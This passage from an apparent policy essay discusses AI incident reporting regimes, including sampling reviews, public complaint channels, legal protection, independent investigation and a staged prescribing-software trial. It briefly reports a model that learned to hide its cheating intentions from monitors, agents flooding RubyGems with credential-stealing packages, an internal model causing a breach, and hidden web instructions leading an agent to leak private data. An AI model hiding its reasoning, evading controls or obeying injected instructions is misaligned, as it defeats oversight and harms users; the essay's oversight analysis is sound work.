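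By the same standard, getting the upper limit on the error rate down to 0.1% would require about 3,700 checks with no errors found, which is more than the number of pairs. In medicine, each check may take a physician several minutes, so random review is a good way to find common errors that nobody complains about, but finding rare ones takes a great deal of physician time. A company can add a targeted review of risky cases, such as patients who take many drugs, as long as it reports those results separately, because mixing them with the random sample would make the overall error rate look too high.

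### Reports from outside the company

Reports that bypass the operator can reveal incidents the operator missed or chose not to report. New York's RAISE Act will let members of the public report critical safety incidents through the same state mechanism as developers, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

Few people are likely to use such a channel without encouragement. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency only 10%. A trial could compensate by showing the regulator's contact details inside the product, or by automatically sending the regulator a copy of complaints about harm.

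Outsiders also send false reports and duplicates. A viral video of one robotaxi could produce 500 complaints, and a rival company could make up others. The regulator can match reports by time, place and product, then ask the company for its logs. This takes work, but duplicates can add useful information. In the US database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that other sources had also submitted. Austin's school bus cameras added evidence about a fault that Waymo already knew of.

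### Usage figures and pooled records

Besides usage figures and version numbers, regulators need a measure of use that reflects exposure to the risk. Most aviation researchers divide accidents by flights rather than miles, because around 70% of the accidents that destroyed an aircraft happened during takeoff, climb, approach and landing, which take up about 6% of flight time. Dividing by miles would make an airline with short flights look more dangerous than it is. For a medical chatbot, the number of questions about chest pain may be a better denominator than the total number of messages, most of which could be small talk.

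Companies may object that usage figures and release dates reveal their growth and plans to competitors. A regulator could receive the exact numbers in confidence and publish only ranges. If it published six incidents in 10,000 to 20,000 uses, readers would know that the rate was between 3 and 6 per 10,000 uses.

Pooling reports across companies can connect failures that look isolated to each company, which is especially important when several products use the same underlying model. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes a common standard for government, industry and non-profit organisations. In American cybersecurity, without a common standard, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

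Pooled records are hard to compare even in aviation, which has had common definitions for decades. Kolomiiets combined 128 sources into 279,485 events and found that one crash could appear in three countries' files with three different death tolls. Only 41.5% of the records included the operator's name, and the combined database has no usage figures. AI regulators could avoid some of these problems by agreeing at the start on a few compulsory fields: the product, the underlying model, the version, when the failure began, when someone noticed it, and the amount of use. Each country could still keep its own legal definition of harm.

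### Protection for early reports

Fear of punishment or lawsuits discourages people from reporting incidents. In a survey of healthcare staff that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes legal protection for AI developers that take part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit and gradually get it back if they participate in good faith. Bastians and Herbosch suggest a milder version for Europe, in which the AI Office would presume good faith if a company reports all of its incidents.

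Protection can also let a careless company escape responsibility by confessing first. Aviation rules limit this risk by excluding victims' injuries and deliberate violations from protection and by allowing the use of evidence from other sources. But the FAA's rules protect individuals, and some would not suit a company. One requires five years without a violation. A pilot can meet that requirement, but a company with millions of users may break several rules in a month. Keeping the requirement would exclude most large developers, and dropping it would protect repeat offenders. A compromise would be to protect the first report of each kind of failure and withdraw protection if the company does not fix the problem.

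The ten-day limit would transfer better, especially because it starts when a person should have known of the mistake. If a deadline starts only when a company discovers a mistake, the company has an incentive not to look for one. Under a "should have known" rule, Anthropic would have had to argue that ten weeks was a reasonable time to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

### Independent investigation

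A report can show that an agent failed without showing why, and the right fix depends on the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes into three groups: how developers built the system, the situation it was in, and mistakes in how it understood or carried out the task. Suppose an agent emails a customer's private data to a stranger. Its developer may have failed to filter hostile text, a web page may have contained hidden instructions, and the agent may have mistaken those instructions for the user's.

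To tell the causes apart, Ezell and colleagues recommend that investigators get the agent's activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the tools the agent used. Public databases rarely provide any of these, and an investigator who depends on the company's goodwill may not get them either. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let in outside investigators, but they and the company agreed that some topics would not be examined.

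The Institute for Law & AI, which published the article by Bastians and Herbosch, recommends giving California the power to demand records and testimony and to examine AI systems with outside experts. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. Companies have reason to worry about trade secrets and users' privacy, so investigators might work on the company's premises and publish only their conclusions. Companies are more willing to cooperate with investigators who cannot punish them, such as those at the National Transportation Safety Board.

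Even with full access, investigators can't always rely on the reasoning a model writes down. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, and the model learned to hide its intentions while continuing to misbehave. Investigators therefore need records of what an agent did as well as its written reasoning.

### Which metrics to drop

Each new report leaves regulators less attention for existing ones, so a regulator should also remove metrics that cannot change a decision. It can ask in advance what value of each metric would make it pause, narrow or expand the trial. If nobody can name such a value, the regulator should consider removing the metric.

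A metric that has never changed a decision may still change one later. The count of missed hard stops in Nolla's acne trial could stay at zero for a year and still be worth tracking, because a single miss would matter.

Dropping a metric also ends a record that might later become useful. When California replaced its disengagement figures in 2026, it ended a series that went back years. Companies could instead keep logging figures that are cheap to collect automatically, without analysing or submitting them, so that the regulator could ask for the history if a new problem appeared. They would save money by ending the written explanations and meetings, which cost far more than storage.

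### Looking for emergent harms

None of these designs will reliably find a harm that is invisible in any individual case. Sidhu and colleagues note that some people want companies to report all incidents, partly because harms that seem trivial alone can be severe in total. But reports of trivial events will help only if someone adds them up, and nobody will report an event that seems normal.

Population-level comparison starts from outcomes rather than incidents. Kesari's study, for example, compared identity theft complaints across states. To find out whether AI prescribing spreads antibiotic resistance, health authorities could introduce the software in randomly chosen districts first and compare their laboratory results with those of districts still waiting for it.

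The comparison is less likely to detect a harm where only a small share of people use the system. Suppose 5% of a city's million residents use an app that doubles their risk of a harm that normally affects 1,000 people there each year. The app adds about 50 cases, but the total often varies by 30 or more by chance. A small trial may therefore have to concentrate its users in a few places.

Slow harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, require researchers to follow the same people for months or years. They could ask users about their sleep, friendships and time online before they start using the chatbot and at regular intervals afterward. Basch and colleagues followed cancer patients long enough to compare survival over more than two years. By contrast, the larger follow-up of AI Consult in Kenya ended after 14 days, which was long enough for many acute illnesses but too short to reveal a gradual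 loss of clinicians' skills.

Dropout can distort the results. If 100 of 1,000 users become dependent, and half of them and 20% of the others stop answering, the survey will find 50 dependent users among 770 respondents, or 6.5%, when the true share is 10%. A comparison group is also needed because lonely people may be more likely to use a chatbot heavily in the first place.

To detect harms that arise between systems, the operator has to record which systems exchanged messages, used the same data or acted on the same target. It can then look for failures that coincide more often than they would by chance. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis is stuck 0.1% of the time, so that on average one is stuck at any given moment. If the cars failed independently, the chance of finding ten or more stuck at once would be about 1 in 9 million. Ten stuck cars would therefore point to a shared cause. California's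 new question about whether several cars stopped at once is a simple version of this check.

No company can see all the interactions between its systems and those of others. Developers that release their models for anyone to download may not see at all how people use them. To address this, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) proposes collecting reports along the whole supply chain, including from the businesses that turn a model into a product.

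### A plan for 50,000 patients

Suppose a company wants to test software that renews prescriptions. The plan below has three stages and 50,000 patients in total. Assistants try to contact every patient after two weeks and reach 90% of them. The company may update the software between stages but not during them, so each stage counts only its own patients.

| Stage | Patients | Renewals that physicians review | Lowest rate of serious errors the review would probably show | Lowest rate of serious harm the follow-up would probably show |
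|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | All, before the patient gets the medicine | 1 in 170 | 1 in 150 |
| 2 | 4,500 | 600 at random, afterwards | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,350 |
| 3 | 45,000 | 1,500 at random, afterwards | 1 in 500 | 1 in 13,500 |

"Probably" here means a 95% chance of at least one case, and the harm must be one that almost never occurs without the software. The harm figure for the first stage describes the software and physicians together, as in Nolla's trial. If the company waited for complaints and heard of only 6% of harms, the rarest harm the third stage would probably reveal is one that affects 1 patient in 900, instead of 1 in 13,500.

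At ten minutes each, the 2,600 reviews would take about 430 hours, compared with more than 8,300 hours for all 50,000 renewals. The physicians should not work for the company. The regulator could test the physicians by adding 50 invented cases with known errors. If they caught only 40, the third stage's upper limit on the error rate would rise from 1 in 500 to 1 in 400.

The company and the regulator agree on the stopping rule before the first patient joins. The trial pauses if the software renews a drug that the patient's record clearly rules out, and it resumes only after independent physicians have found the cause and checked the fix. If the same fault returns, the trial ends.

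Deaths need a different rule, because an automatic stop at the first one would end almost any trial of this size. If 1% of such patients die each year, about 19 of the 50,000 will die within two weeks of a renewal even if the software makes no errors. Independent physicians should still examine each death.

For hospital admissions due to drug reactions, the plan uses Kulldorff's sequential test. Suppose 1 in 2,000 similar patients would have such an admission within two weeks anyway. In the third stage, the trial pauses if the count reaches any of these limits:

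| Patients reached | Admissions expected without the software | Admissions that pause the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 13 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 20 |
| 40,000 | 20 | 34 |

These limits give the trial more than an 80% chance of detecting software that doubles the admission rate, but it would probably miss software that raises the rate by half.

Several other dangers could remain invisible after all 50,000 patients:

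- A severe harm that strikes 1 patient in 50,000 would have a 44% chance of not appearing among those the assistants reached in the third stage.
- The assistants would not reach about 5,000 patients, some of them perhaps because they were in hospital or had died. Checking hospital and death records would narrow this gap.
- Patients who stay on an outdated medicine may come to harm years later.
- A fault that affects only one clinic's record format won't appear if that clinic is not in the trial.
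- The next version of the software may have faults that this one did not.

The regulator could let the company expand after a clean third stage, but for these reasons it should keep the follow-up and a smaller random review.

### Proposals from 2026

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation known as GovAI, published recommendations for frontier developers in September 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, and the companies involved, and not through compulsory reports. It calls on governments to:

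1. require reports of near misses
2. include incidents during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases
4. make it easier to tell whose agent was responsible
5. specify which data developers must keep
6. test legal protection for candid, early reports
7. make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

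The Hugging Face breach particularly supports the second and fourth recommendations, because an internal model was the main cause and the victim could not tell whose model it was. The seventh matters because a report prevents harm only if someone acts on it.

Matias and Zhang, of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, wrote their October memo in response to New York's RAISE Act. They object that the law decides which models to cover by the money and computing power spent on training them. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. They also want common standards for reports, cheaper ways to file them, and rules on investigators'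 conflicts of interest.

Their criteria fit the danger better than computing power does but are harder to apply. A developer knows how much computing power it used, but two lawyers could easily disagree about how independently an agent acts. The Institute for Law & AI's recommendations for California partly avoid this problem by listing events that anyone with the logs could recognise, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. Developers would have to report these events whether or not anyone was harmed, and maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them. The state could add new categories without a new law and confidentially warn other developers with the same weakness.

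### The case for narrow duties

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wants to keep most near misses out of compulsory reporting. Its paper *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that broad definitions would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. Very short deadlines could also produce unreliable accounts if companies had to explain a failure before they understood it. If companies had to tell the government about any weakness they disclosed to a competitor, they might stop telling each other.

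Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also defends clear, limited rules. It argues that the field lacks agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, and that the reports California already requires will help lawmakers refine the law. But it concedes that a fixed threshold for computing power may stop matching the capabilities it was meant to capture.

The Forum's members have an interest in the outcome because they would have to file the extra reports. But the large number of uninformative drug-trial reports supports their warning about volume, and the encryption loophole shows how companies exploit a poorly written definition. A simple solution to the deadline problem is to require a brief notice first and an analysis later.

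Their preferred alternative, voluntary sharing, has less evidence behind it. Since March 2025, the Forum's members have had an agreement to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements but does not describe any. Anthropic searched its own tests for break-ins only after OpenAI had gone public about Hugging Face, although both companies were part of the agreement. According to Bastians and Herbosch, OpenAI did not report to the EU's AI Office a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials.

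A legislature could test the two positions by requiring reports of a short list of near misses for two years. The receiving agency would record whether each report contained information new to it and whether anyone acted on the report. If very few reports contained new information or led to action, the duty to report could lapse.
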